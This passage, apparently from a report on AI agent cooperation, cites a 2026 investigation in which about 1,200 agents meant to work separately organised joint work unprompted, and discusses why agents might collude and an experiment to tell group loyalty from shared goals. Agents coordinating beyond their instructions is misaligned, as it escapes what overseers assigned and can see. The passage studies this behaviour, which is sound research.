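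There is also evidence of large-scale cooperation outside experiments designed to measure it. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that, in July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately organised joint work without being told to. The agents were not all copies of one model, and their coordination sometimes broke down.

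Agents might cooperate like this because they value their group's success, because they merely happen to want the same thing, or because similar agents may find it easier to predict each other. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* suggests separating the first two explanations by giving a copy a reward that conflicts with the agent's own. An agent that values its group's success should keep helping, while one that was only pursuing a shared goal should stop.
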